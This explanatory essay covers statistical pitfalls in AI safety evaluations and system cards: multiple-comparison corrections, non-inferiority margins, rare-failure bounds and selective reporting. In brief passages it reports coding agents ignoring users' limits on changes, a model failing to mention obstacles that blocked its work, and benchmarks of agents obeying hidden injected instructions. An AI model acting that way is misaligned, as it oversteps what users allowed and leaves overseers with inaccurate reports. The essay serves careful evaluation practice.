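Developers sometimes use statistical significance to dismiss bad results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) compares the model with its predecessors in nine categories of harmful content. GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 in six categories and higher in three. OpenAI concludes that the two models are on a par and that "For most categories, regressions are not statistically significant." It does not identify the categories with significant regressions or give sample sizes beside the table. Four of the categories are shown here.

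| Category | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
| Hate | 92.7% | 94.3% | 86.8% |
| Self-harm | 96.1% | 98.7% | 95.9% |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

The fall in the extremism score could be noise or strong evidence, depending on the number of prompts. GPT-5.4 failed on none of them, so if both models answered the same prompts, every prompt on which they differed went against GPT-5.5. If the models were equally safe, each difference would be equally likely to go against either model. With three such prompts, the chance that all three went against GPT-5.5 would be one in eight.

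| Number of prompts | GPT-5.5's failures | One-sided p-value | Significant at 0.05? | Significant after Bonferroni for nine categories? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 0.125 | no | no |
| 80 | 6 | 0.016 | yes | no |
| 120 | 9 | 0.002 | yes | yes |

A correction could not have reversed OpenAI's wrongful dismissal of a regression, because corrections only make significance harder to reach. With 80 prompts, a correction would have given OpenAI a reason to dismiss another regression. With 40 prompts, the result is not significant even without a correction, but as Fleming writes in *Identifying and Addressing Safety Signals in Clinical Trials*, "safety is not established by failure to establish excess risk". The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's failure rate runs from about 2% to 20%, which should not reassure anyone.

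OpenAI had a better reason for setting aside the fall in the hate score, because it investigated and found that the failures came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Flagged results should be investigated this way, but OpenAI reports no similar check on the categories that improved, where grading errors could just as easily have raised the score.

Developers do not always treat improvements and regressions the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) described the model's gains on self-harm and non-violent illicit activity as statistically significant, but reported that a fall on erotic images "had low statistical significance". In the April figures, those gains over GPT-5.2 were 2.6 and 0.7 points, and GPT-5.5 then lost 2.8 and 0.7 points in the same categories. If the number of prompts stayed the same, the losses are about as well supported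 as the gains, but OpenAI singled out only the gains.

The reversal is not surprising, because OpenAI had picked the two gains from a table of several categories, so they were probably somewhat overstated. By EMEA's reasoning, a multiplicity correction was appropriate in March, when OpenAI was announcing improvements, but not in April, when the question was whether anything had got worse.

OpenAI does report some regressions without explaining them away. In November 2025, it reported that one version of GPT-5.1 had become worse at handling self-harm prompts with images, and said it was working on improvements. In the GPT-5.5 card, it reports significant increases in some kinds of misbehaviour by coding agents, such as ignoring users' limits on which changes to make. It also gives 95% confidence intervals for the results on the fixed set of jailbreaks it used on GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI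 called the fall in Astra's hate score on the image tests not statistically significant. Giving the same kind of interval for that score would show readers how large a fall could have gone undetected.

### One main outcome or several

A developer can avoid most corrections by naming one primary outcome in advance. This can have a drawback when the outcome is a possible harm, as a trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows. The trial tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models of mid-2025, and gave them eight weeks to complete a set of harmless practice tasks.

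The primary outcome, registered before the trial, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so (p = 0.759). Because so few succeeded, the trial provided little evidence about whether AI helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

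Hong and colleagues measured success in each of four tasks as secondary outcomes. They did not correct for the four tests, because each task involves a distinct skill and they considered a correction too conservative. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Neither result would be significant at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125 for four tests. If the true difference is the 13.5 points seen among all participants, a trial of this size would detect it about half the time without a correction and less than a third of the time with one.

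Regulators might disagree about whether secondary outcomes need a correction. EFPIA (2017), the European drug industry's federation, observed that a new European draft guideline required one only for secondary outcomes meant to support firm conclusions, while an American draft seemed to require one for all secondary outcomes. EMEA's 2002 guidance is stricter on one point, since it lets a company claim a benefit on a secondary outcome only if the primary outcome succeeded. By that standard, Hong and colleagues went too far when they wrote in their discussion that access to AI "did improve cell culture performance".

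But that standard exists to stop companies from overstating benefits, and here the benefit being measured is help with potentially dangerous skills. This difference affects which participants to analyse. ICH E9 recommends analysing everyone when a company wants to prove that a drug works, because people who drop out dilute the effect and keep the estimate modest. When the aim is to show that two treatments do not differ, it warns that the same dilution can make them look too similar. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who left or missed too many sessions as failures. A reader worried about misuse should therefore give the result for regular attenders more weight than a drug regulator assessing a benefit would, though attendance may have depended on having AI.

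The researchers also combined all five tasks, including a preliminary one, in a hierarchical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of at least some improvement. This approach uses the evidence from every task without a separate correction for multiple comparisons, but the researchers chose the model after the trial, and the interval includes both a modest hindrance and a large boost. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the same people took part throughout and had to finish one step before starting the next.

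The cell-culture result is a strong enough warning sign to justify another trial that uses newer models and makes cell culture the primary outcome. The models in this trial are now more than a year old, so even a precise answer about them would have left the current risk uncertain.

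## Claiming that a model is safe in every subgroup

A developer that tests a new model in 20 languages must correct for 20 tests before announcing that the model has become safer in some of them. It needs no correction to announce that the model is acceptably safe in all 20, but it does need more data and a definition of "acceptable".

### When one success is enough and when every test must pass

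For the claim that the model improved in at least one language, the null hypothesis is that it improved in none. If the null hypothesis is true, a false positive in any of the 20 tests produces a false claim, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each test to 0.25%.

Now take the claim that the model is acceptable in every language, meaning that its failure rate is always less than 3 percentage points above the old model's. The null hypothesis is that it is unacceptable in at least one. The developer tests each language at the 5% threshold and makes the claim only if all 20 pass. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proved that this joint claim has an error rate of at most 5%:

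1. Suppose the claim is false. Then the model is unacceptable in at least one language, say Zulu.
2. The developer makes the claim only if every test passes, so the Zulu test must pass.
3. The Zulu test passes an unacceptable model at most 5% of the time.
4. The developer therefore makes the false claim at most 5% of the time.

The argument works for any number of languages, however closely their results are related. Statisticians call the method an intersection-union test. The null hypothesis is a union (the model is unacceptable in Zulu, or in Thai, and so on), and the developer rejects it only in the intersection of the separate rejections, which means every language must pass its own test. Berger's example is upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. A joint statistical model of all nine would be hard to write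 down, but a buyer can test each one separately.

The economists Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022) object in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"* that this rule can be far too strict. A drug that does nothing for either of two independent outcomes passes both tests at a 2.5% threshold only 0.06% of the time. A threshold of 15.8% for each test would raise the joint error rate to 2.5%.

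That calculation assumes the drug fails on both outcomes. A drug that works very well on one and not at all on the other would pass 15.8% of the time. Berger showed that, in general, the worst case is a drug that just misses one standard and easily meets all the others. With 20 languages and a 5% target, the economists' reasoning would give a threshold of 86% per test, and a model that was excellent in 19 languages and unacceptable in Zulu could pass about 86% of the time. The strict rule is right here because people break safety results down by language largely to find the one language where the model does badly.

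The developer can skip the correction only if it drops the whole claim when any language fails. If three languages fail and it announces that the model is acceptable in the other 17, it is making a separate claim about each one, and the correction applies because any of those claims could be wrong.

| Claim about 20 languages | What makes the claim false | Threshold per test for a 5% error rate |
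|---|---|---|
| The model improved in at least one | It improved in none | 0.25% (Bonferroni) |
| The model is acceptable in all 20 | It is unacceptable in at least one | 5% |
| The model is acceptable in the languages that passed | It is unacceptable in at least one of those | 0.25% (Bonferroni) |

Correcting for every subgroup on a list of this kind can greatly raise the upper limit on each one's error rate. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which deals with AI in clinical decisions, issues separate certificates for subgroups and corrects for all of them. In one group of 42 cases, the system made no errors, yet the upper limit on its error rate was 21.6% after the correction. A single uncorrected test at the 5% threshold would have given 6.9%.

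Testing several models also requires a correction, because each one is another chance of a false pass. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a developer that tests 100 unacceptable candidates on the same data and releases one if any passes. The developer released a harmful model 97.5% of the time. Dividing the threshold by the number of candidates, but not by the number of subgroups, reduced this to 3.0%.

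### The cost in power

Testing more subgroups reduces statistical power when the model must pass every test. Suppose the new model is as safe as the old one in all 20 languages, and each language test would pass such a model 90% of the time. If the tests are independent, the model has a 0.9^20, or 12%, chance of passing all of them, so the developer would fail to certify it about 88% of the time.

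To pass all 20 tests 90% of the time, the model needs a pass rate per test of 0.9^(1/20), or about 99.5%. The required number of prompts is proportional to (z₁ + z₂)², where z₁ is the normal quantile for the threshold (1.645 for 5%) and z₂ is the quantile for the pass rate. Raising the pass rate per test from 90% to 99.5% increases z₂ from 1.28 to 2.56 and the square from 8.6 to 17.7, so the required sample roughly doubles. If both models fail on 5% of prompts and the limit is 3 points, the developer needs about 1,870 prompts per model in each language instead of about 900. A Bonferroni correction, which is unnecessary here, would raise this to about 3,040.

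These figures are somewhat pessimistic. Tests that share prompts or a grader tend to pass or fail together, which raises the chance of passing them all. The developer can also give both models the same prompts and analyse the differences, which halves the number of prompts needed if the two models' results on a prompt have a correlation of 0.5.

Even so, there may not be enough data. When Zhang and colleagues applied their procedure to real models trained on a public dataset of digits, it kept the old model in every run because the tests were too weak to certify the new one.

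### Why "no significant decline" is not enough

A rule that calls the model safe if no language shows a significant decline is easiest to pass when the tests are least able to detect one. The table compares this rule with one that requires evidence that the failure rate has risen by less than 3 percentage points. The old model fails on 5% of prompts, the new one fails on either 5% or 10%, and both rules use a 5% significance threshold.

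| Prompts per model | Rule | Equally safe model passes | Model that is 5 points worse passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No significant decline | 95% | 62% |
| 100 | Decline shown to be under 3 points | 25% | 1% |
| 1,000 | No significant decline | 95% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | Decline shown to be under 3 points | 92% | less than 0.1% |

With 100 prompts, a developer using the "no significant decline" rule would usually release a model that fails twice as often as the old one. The developer would also gain nothing by running more prompts, since a good model passes the test 95% of the time however many are run, and a bad model becomes more likely to fail it. Under the other rule, a developer with a good model benefits from running more prompts.

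Correcting for multiple comparisons makes the lenient rule even more lenient. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, one subgroup declined by 2.2 points when the limit was 2, and the developer released the model unless some subgroup showed significant harm after a Bonferroni correction. With 512 examples per subgroup, the developer released the model 92.7% of the time when there was one subgroup and 99.7% when there were 32. Under the intersection-union test, the model was released 2.6% of the time with 32 subgroups. Hardly any test could have reliably flagged a decline so close to the limit, but the correction still made a wrong release more likely.

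The stricter rule in the table is a non-inferiority test. The developer fixes a margin in advance, the largest decline it would accept. The null hypothesis is that the new model is worse than the reference by at least this margin. The developer claims non-inferiority only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies on the acceptable side of the margin. With a margin of 3 points, an interval from 1 point better to 2 points worse passes, while one from 4 points better to 5 points worse fails, although neither shows a significant decline.

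An equivalence test requires the whole confidence interval to lie within the margin in both directions. This suits a claim that a model treats two groups alike, where a gap in either direction would be a problem. The usual version uses two one-sided tests, one against "worse by at least the margin" and one against "better by at least the margin". Both must pass, so this is an intersection-union test, and neither test needs a correction for multiple comparisons.

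A difference can also be statistically significant and still acceptable. With the simple-tools scaffold, Gringras found a 0.8-point drop that was significant (p = 0.017) but within his 2-point margin. That figure was pooled across models, however, and some models' scores rose while others fell.

Passing a non-inferiority test also means little if the test could not have shown a difference. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that an insensitive trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are. The same happens if an AI grader misses half of all failures, because a real gap of 4 points then looks like 2 and fits within a margin of 3. Prompts so easy that every model passes them are worse, because almost any model would then pass the non-inferiority test.

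### Who sets the margin, and when

A margin of 20 points would let nearly any model pass, so the choice of margin matters as much as the test. The EMA expects drug companies to justify their margins by what patients would find clinically acceptable, and recommends consulting outside experts or patient representatives. If no feasible trial could rule out an important difference, the company should say so rather than pick an "achievable" margin. AI developers usually set their margins without an outside check.

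Krishnamachari suggests basing the margin on a real requirement instead of a round number. For a safety evaluation, the natural requirement is a limit on extra harm. If users send 10,000 requests of one kind a day, a margin of 3 percentage points allows up to 300 more failures daily. That might be tolerable for rude jokes but would not be for help with weapons, so using one margin for every type of harm is hard to defend.

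Precedents from other fields are a poor justification for a margin. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) defends the margin in its tests of a detection model partly by citing a trial of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia, which allowed a difference of 8 points. That figure reflects a judgement about treating sick children with antibiotics and has no bearing on how unevenly a detector may treat different groups of people.

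A margin relative to the previous model also lets small declines add up. If each of five releases is 3 points worse than the last, the fifth is 15 points worse than the original, even though each may have been just within the limit. Comparing each release with a fixed reference, or with an absolute limit on the failure rate, prevents this.

If the developer chooses the margin after seeing the data, it can always pass the test by making the margin slightly wider than the interval. Such a pass is weak evidence. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, cite a calculation by Ng showing that an identical repeat of the experiment would pass only half the time if the margin were set at the edge of the interval.

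AI researchers sometimes set margins after seeing their results, and some disclose it. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models' internal activations, reports five differences that all fall within a margin of 7 points. It discloses that a reviewer suggested this margin after the main results were known, and therefore calls the analysis exploratory. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derives its margins from the data and treats them only as "exclusion bounds", meaning effect sizes that the data rule out. It treats one very wide bound as inconclusive.

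Koobs and Koning argue that analysts can rarely justify a particular margin, and should normally report the smallest margin that the data support at a confidence level fixed in advance. A developer would then publish "at most 2.8 points worse in Swahili", and a reader whose own limit is 2 points would know that the evidence isn't strong enough. The analyst still may not choose the confidence level after seeing the results, unless the method uses e-values designed to allow it.

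Uncorrected limits are enough to bound the largest decline across subgroups. Suppose the developer computes an uncorrected 95% upper limit for the decline in each of the 20 languages, and the largest is 2.8 points. It can then state with 95% confidence that no language got worse by more than 2.8 points. This holds because the limit for the language with the largest true decline is too low at most 5% of the time, and the largest of the 20 limits is at least as high as that one. But a reader who wants to rely on all 20 limits at once needs corrected ones.

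### Failures too rare for the sample

Many of the harms that matter most almost never occur in testing. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n random prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on p of about 3/n, so zero failures in 300 prompts shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credit this 3/n rule to Hanley and recommend it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

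By the argument above, zero failures in 300 prompts in each of 20 languages supports the claim that the failure rate is below 1% in every language, without a correction for multiple comparisons. But a model that fails on only one prompt in 1,000, a tenth of the limit, would have about a 0.2% chance of passing all 6,000 prompts. A better design uses 1,000 prompts per language and allows up to four failures in each, which keeps the error rate below 5% and passes the same model about 93% of the time.

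For a severe harm, 1% is far too high a limit. If the true rate is one in 10,000 and users send a million such requests a day, the model fails 100 times a day, yet a test of 300 prompts has a 97% chance of finding no failures. A holdout set of 300 more prompts would have the same chance of finding none, so the developer would learn little from two clean results. A Bonferroni correction for 20 languages only raises the upper limit from 1% to 2%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million prompts without a failure.

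Other evidence can sometimes make up for limited test data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should combine the zero count with what they already know, because upper limits meant to be cautious can lead to bad decisions later. For instance, a developer that ranked harms by their upper limits would prioritize whichever it had tested least. However, the developer would often supply the prior knowledge itself, and if that prior were confident, a safety claim could rest mostly on it instead of on testing.

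How much harm a benchmark failure rate implies also depends on how often users make the kind of request being tested. Yu and colleagues multiply the two rates. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts on one benchmark, and about 0.05% of real conversations in another dataset concerned self-harm. Together these give roughly one unrefused self-harm request per 100,000 queries. The estimate assumes that users phrase their requests much as the benchmark does.

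### Users who search for failures

All the limits so far apply to the average rate at which the model fails on requests drawn at random from some population. Even the claim "safe in every language" concerns 20 such averages, one for each language. A worst-case claim is that no request, or none that a determined person could find, makes the model do something harmful, and a low average failure rate is little evidence for that claim.

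Suppose one in 10,000 variations on a harmful request gets past a model's safeguards. The 300-prompt test will probably find none of them. An attacker who uses a program to try 50,000 independent variations has a 99% chance of finding at least one, and can then reuse it or post it online. Corrections and holdouts don't help here, because both deal with prompts drawn at random from one source, and the attacker's prompts come from elsewhere.

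Testers can also search for subgroups where a model fails. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this while limiting false alarms. An auditor starts with one unit of pretend money and repeatedly bets that the model performs below a set standard in some subgroup, choosing each bet based on earlier results. If the model meets the standard in every subgroup, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. An auditor who reaches 20 units therefore has good evidence of a real weakness, regardless of how they chose their bets. This sometimes takes as few as 20 observations.

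A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Because the auditor looks for difficult cases, the auditor cannot use the results to estimate an average failure rate. The results show only that this auditor's strategy did not work, and Zhou and colleagues warn against general claims of robustness when the auditor is weak. They prove that passing certifies the model if the budget is large enough and the strategy would eventually find any weakness that exists. The proof covers only subgroups that make up at least some minimum share of requests, so it may not cover a jailbreak built on one strange string of characters, which appears in almost no requests until someone shares it.

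A developer making a worst-case claim has to describe who attacked the model, how skilled they were, what access they had, and how many attempts they made. If the developer reports that "ten experienced testers found no working jailbreak in two weeks", readers can compare that effort with what they expect from the attackers they worry about. A confidence interval from random prompts cannot replace this description.

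## Choosing which results to publish

Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg all require the number of tests in the family. A reader of a system card can count the evaluations the developer published, but usually cannot count the ones it ran and left out.

### Correcting with the wrong count

Suppose a new model is exactly as safe as its predecessor, and the developer compares the two in 400 independent slices. At the 5% threshold, about ten slices will show a significant improvement by chance and about ten a significant decline. The developer publishes 20 slices, including all the improvements and none of the declines. A careful reader counts 20 comparisons and applies a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025. The chance that at least one false improvement passes this threshold is 39%, compared with 2.5% if the developer had run only 20 comparisons.

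Data miners can avoid this problem by reporting the size of their search and releasing their data. A sceptic can then choose a different family of tests, redo the correction or repeat the search. A reader of a system card generally can't do any of this, because only the developer has the prompts, the answers and the record of what it tried.

Much of that record may concern tests that outsiders do not know about. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. Those working in industry said their own safety evaluations relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and did not use published benchmarks. Five interviews cannot show how common this is, but if it is typical, the tests that most affect release decisions are also the least visible to outsiders.

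A reader who doesn't know how many tests were run can sometimes calculate how many it would take for a result to lose significance. Under a Bonferroni correction, the Amharic result is no longer significant if there were more than 62 tests, but a p-value of one in a million remains significant with up to 50,000. The missing count therefore matters most for borderline results. But the calculation requires a p-value, or at least a sample size from which to derive one, and system cards often give neither.

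### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selection in AI testing comes from a popularity ranking, not a safety evaluation. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A model's score depends on how often it wins and how strong its opponents are. A model that leads another by 400 points has ten-to-one odds of beating it.

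*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million of these contests. It found that some companies tested many unreleased models under anonymous labels, and that only the scores of the models they later released became public. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten. The study found no private variants from academic labs.

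The researchers could not see the hidden scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained. Instead, they submitted two identical copies of a small model under different labels. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

The site's operator, Arena, correctly replied that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals overlap. Each score is uncertain by about 21 points either way, so a gap of at least 17 points would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. But the researchers' argument depends on this noise, because a company that submits two copies and publishes the better score benefits from it.

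The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it but report inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary of findings and about 50 points from 20 variants in their main text. Arena objects that these numbers depend on how different the researchers assumed the variants to be. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

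A rough calculation supports something close to Arena's figure. Against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a score is about 11 points after 1,000 votes, which is Arena's minimum for listing a model, and about 6 points after 3,000. If all the variants are equally good, the best score will be too high by these amounts on average:

| Number of variants | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
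|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

A gain of 100 points would require large real differences between the variants. Arena argues that in this case the company has simply found its best model, as a good benchmark should help it do. That seems right as long as the company releases the variant it tested. But even 13 to 22 points of inflation is enough to change a ranking in which four models are within 17 points of each other.

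Both sides have an interest in this dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own rules. Arena also denies that the practice was secret or reserved for favoured companies. It says it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and helped Cohere test nine such models in 2025.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to stop companies from withdrawing scores and to limit how many variants each could test at once, suggesting a limit of three. Arena's rules as of April 2026, published in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, set no such limit, and companies may still receive results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. However, if a company releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted since the release.

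Those new votes work like a holdout set. They correct the winner's inflated score even if nobody outside the company knows how many variants lost. If Arena keeps the old votes in its calculation, the correction is gradual. For example, adding 2,000 new votes to 1,000 old ones would reduce an inflation of 22 points to about 7. An AI developer could similarly retest the results it plans to announce on new prompts. Readers could then trust those numbers without knowing how many results the developer searched through, although they would still learn nothing about the results it left out.

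### Surveys of what developers publish

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared for only one model. The most popular, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Descriptions of what a benchmark measures also varied. Of the announcements that mentioned LiveCodeBench, a programming test, only 53.7% presented it as a test of coding, while others called it a test of reasoning or of agents.

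Developers therefore have plenty of room to choose flattering benchmarks, but the survey cannot show how often they do so. They sell different products, and 28.1% of the benchmarks only came out in 2025, so some variety in the benchmarks they report is natural. To measure selection, someone would have to test a developer's released models on the benchmarks it dropped and see whether the missing scores are worse than the published ones. Baack and colleagues also excluded model cards, where developers put much of their safety reporting, because they were studying how companies advertise capabilities to the public.

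*Evaluation Cards*, a broader project by Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), combines about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, drawn from leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers. The results cover 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, or about 1.4% of those possible. Most of the missing pairings were surely never tested, but a reader cannot tell which ones somebody tested without publishing the results.

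Only one party has reported a result for 98.2% of the pairings, so there is rarely a second figure to check it against. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Selective reporting or different test settings could cause such differences, but readers can seldom tell which from the published record. For 96.5% of the results, at least one basic setting is missing, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

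For safety benchmarks, the developer was the only source in just 0.8% of cases, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks of AI agents. But the project collects results mainly from public leaderboards and shared software, so its figures are weak evidence about the internal evaluations that make up much of a system card.

Even with a complete list of scores, readers would often have no statistical test results to correct for multiple comparisons. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

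### When safety benchmarks disagree

A developer can also mislead readers by choosing which accurate results to publish. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it is working on. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal constraints to meet a performance target.

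They measured the agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's W. For each model, the analyst adds up its ranks on all the benchmarks to get a total, R. If m benchmarks each rank n models, and R̄ is the average total, then

W = 12 × Σ(R − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if every benchmark ranks the models in the same order, and 0 if all the models have equal rank totals. Unrelated rankings give an average W of 1/m for m benchmarks, or 0.25 for four. Li and colleagues found a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94) for the 11 models with complete results, so the rankings agreed no more than they would by chance.

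The exact value is somewhat uncertain because ten of the 11 models scored zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark hardly ranks them. If tied models share a rank, the published scores give a W of about 0.19, still below 0.25. With so few models and benchmarks, W would need to exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed modest agreement.

The reversals for individual models are much too large to be noise. Higher scores are worse in this table:

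| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

On AgentHarm, Grok's 95% confidence interval is 60% to 84%, while the intervals for the other three end at 16% or lower. On AgentDojo, Grok's interval ends at 46%, and the other three intervals begin at 98%.

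Grok's developer could advertise the best AgentDojo score, Anthropic the best ODCV-Bench score, and OpenAI a joint best score on AgentHarm, all from the same data. Neither a correction for multiple comparisons nor a holdout set would remove these contradictions, because the benchmarks measure different behaviour. Ten times as many test items would only make them more certain. The same problem arises when a developer switches between definitions of fairness.

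Stating which risk a claim is about helps, but it isn't enough. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test how models handle hidden instructions, yet three of the models in the table failed every time on one and never on the other. The developer also has to choose the benchmark before seeing the scores, or report every benchmark it ran for that risk. Li and colleagues go further and propose that the whole field adopt a common set of eight to ten benchmarks covering every type of risk. This would leave developers fewer benchmarks to choose from, but they could train their models to do well on that fixed set.

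### Unfavourable results do appear

The argument's third premise is that developers publish only some of the results from their searches. The results they publish include unfavourable ones. When OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported two tests in which the new model more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's earlier system cards also include regressions, some of them statistically significant.

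These disclosures are evidence of some honesty, but they don't help a reader estimate what is missing. A developer that found two regressions and published both looks the same to a reader as one that found 20 and published the two mildest.

Developers also withhold results for reasons other than embarrassment. In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so the public has to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. But readers at least know that evidence is missing, why Anthropic withheld it, and that an outsider has seen it, none of which they know when a developer silently drops an evaluation from a system card.

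### Four rules compared

We can test possible rules on the developer that has 400 slices and no real improvement but wants to announce that its new model is safer in at least one slice.

| Rule | Chance of announcing a false improvement |
|---|---|
| No rule | almost 100% |
| Correct for the 20 published slices | 39% |
| Publish all 400 slices and correct for 400 | 2.5% |
| Register 20 slices in advance and correct for 20 | 2.5% |
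| An outsider retests the best slice on new prompts | 2.5% |

Three of the rules work equally well here, but they have different costs and loopholes.

**Pre-registration** stops a developer from changing the main outcome, the subgroups, the margin or the family of tests after seeing the results. Its main drawback is inflexibility, since a developer cannot register a test for a danger that nobody has thought of. A developer can reduce this problem by also running unregistered tests and labelling them exploratory.

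Evaluators also have good reasons to adjust a test as they go, for instance by rewording prompts that a model misunderstands. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to record what they changed in each round, why, and how the change affected the results. It also tells them to specify, before they start, what they are evaluating for. Neither recommendation requires them to file a plan where outsiders can check it.

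A developer can register a sensitive plan, such as one for testing whether a model helps with weapons, without making it public. It can deposit the plan with a trusted outsider or publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that can later be used to prove that the plan has not changed. A more serious problem is that a developer could register 20 different plans and reveal only the one that gave favorable results, so outsiders need to know how many plans exist.

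Pre-registration seems to be rare in AI evaluation. In Reuel and colleagues' database, the field for a pre-registration link is empty for every benchmark. They fill most fields automatically from existing catalogues, so the empty fields don't prove that nobody pre-registers. Gringras, for example, pre-registered his study of scaffolds. Carro, Burnell and colleagues have proposed PREP-Eval, a protocol for pre-registering evaluations.

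A full list of evaluations would show how many the developer ran. The developer would first have to define what counts as an evaluation, because a debugging run that crashed after ten prompts should not count the same as a complete test. One workable definition is any test whose scores someone at the company saw before the release decision. The list would also give the number of slices, checkpoints and repeat runs for each evaluation.

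Repeat runs matter because models often give different answers to the same prompt. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who ran each task five times recommend publishing how much the results vary from run to run. A developer that publishes this variation cannot report only its best run.

Some evaluations are too sensitive to describe in public. For these, Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, recommends "selective disclosure" in *What information should AI evaluators share?* The term means withholding details that could help someone misuse a model or spoil a test, but not bad scores. ISED suggests giving more detail to governments and other trusted bodies than to the public. A developer could follow this advice and still publish the number of biological-weapons evaluations it ran, without revealing the questions.

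The greatest danger of publishing a full list of results is that it could discourage testing. A developer that must publish every alarming score has a reason to search less widely, and a wide search is valuable in safety work. Giving the full list to an auditor in confidence would weaken this incentive, but readers would then have to trust the auditor.

**Sealed tests held by outsiders** keep the developer from training on the questions or choosing convenient ones. ISED proposes that independent bodies hold back part of each benchmark and compare scores on the public and private parts. In August 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on unseen data in a closed environment (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). The programme starts with image analysis in fields such as quantum science and does not yet cover the safety questions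 discussed here.

The Arena dispute shows that companies could select which results to publish even though Arena is an outsider and its users constantly supply new prompts. Companies could withdraw model variants and keep the scores private. An outside test prevents selective reporting only if the tester publishes every result or at least the number of attempts.

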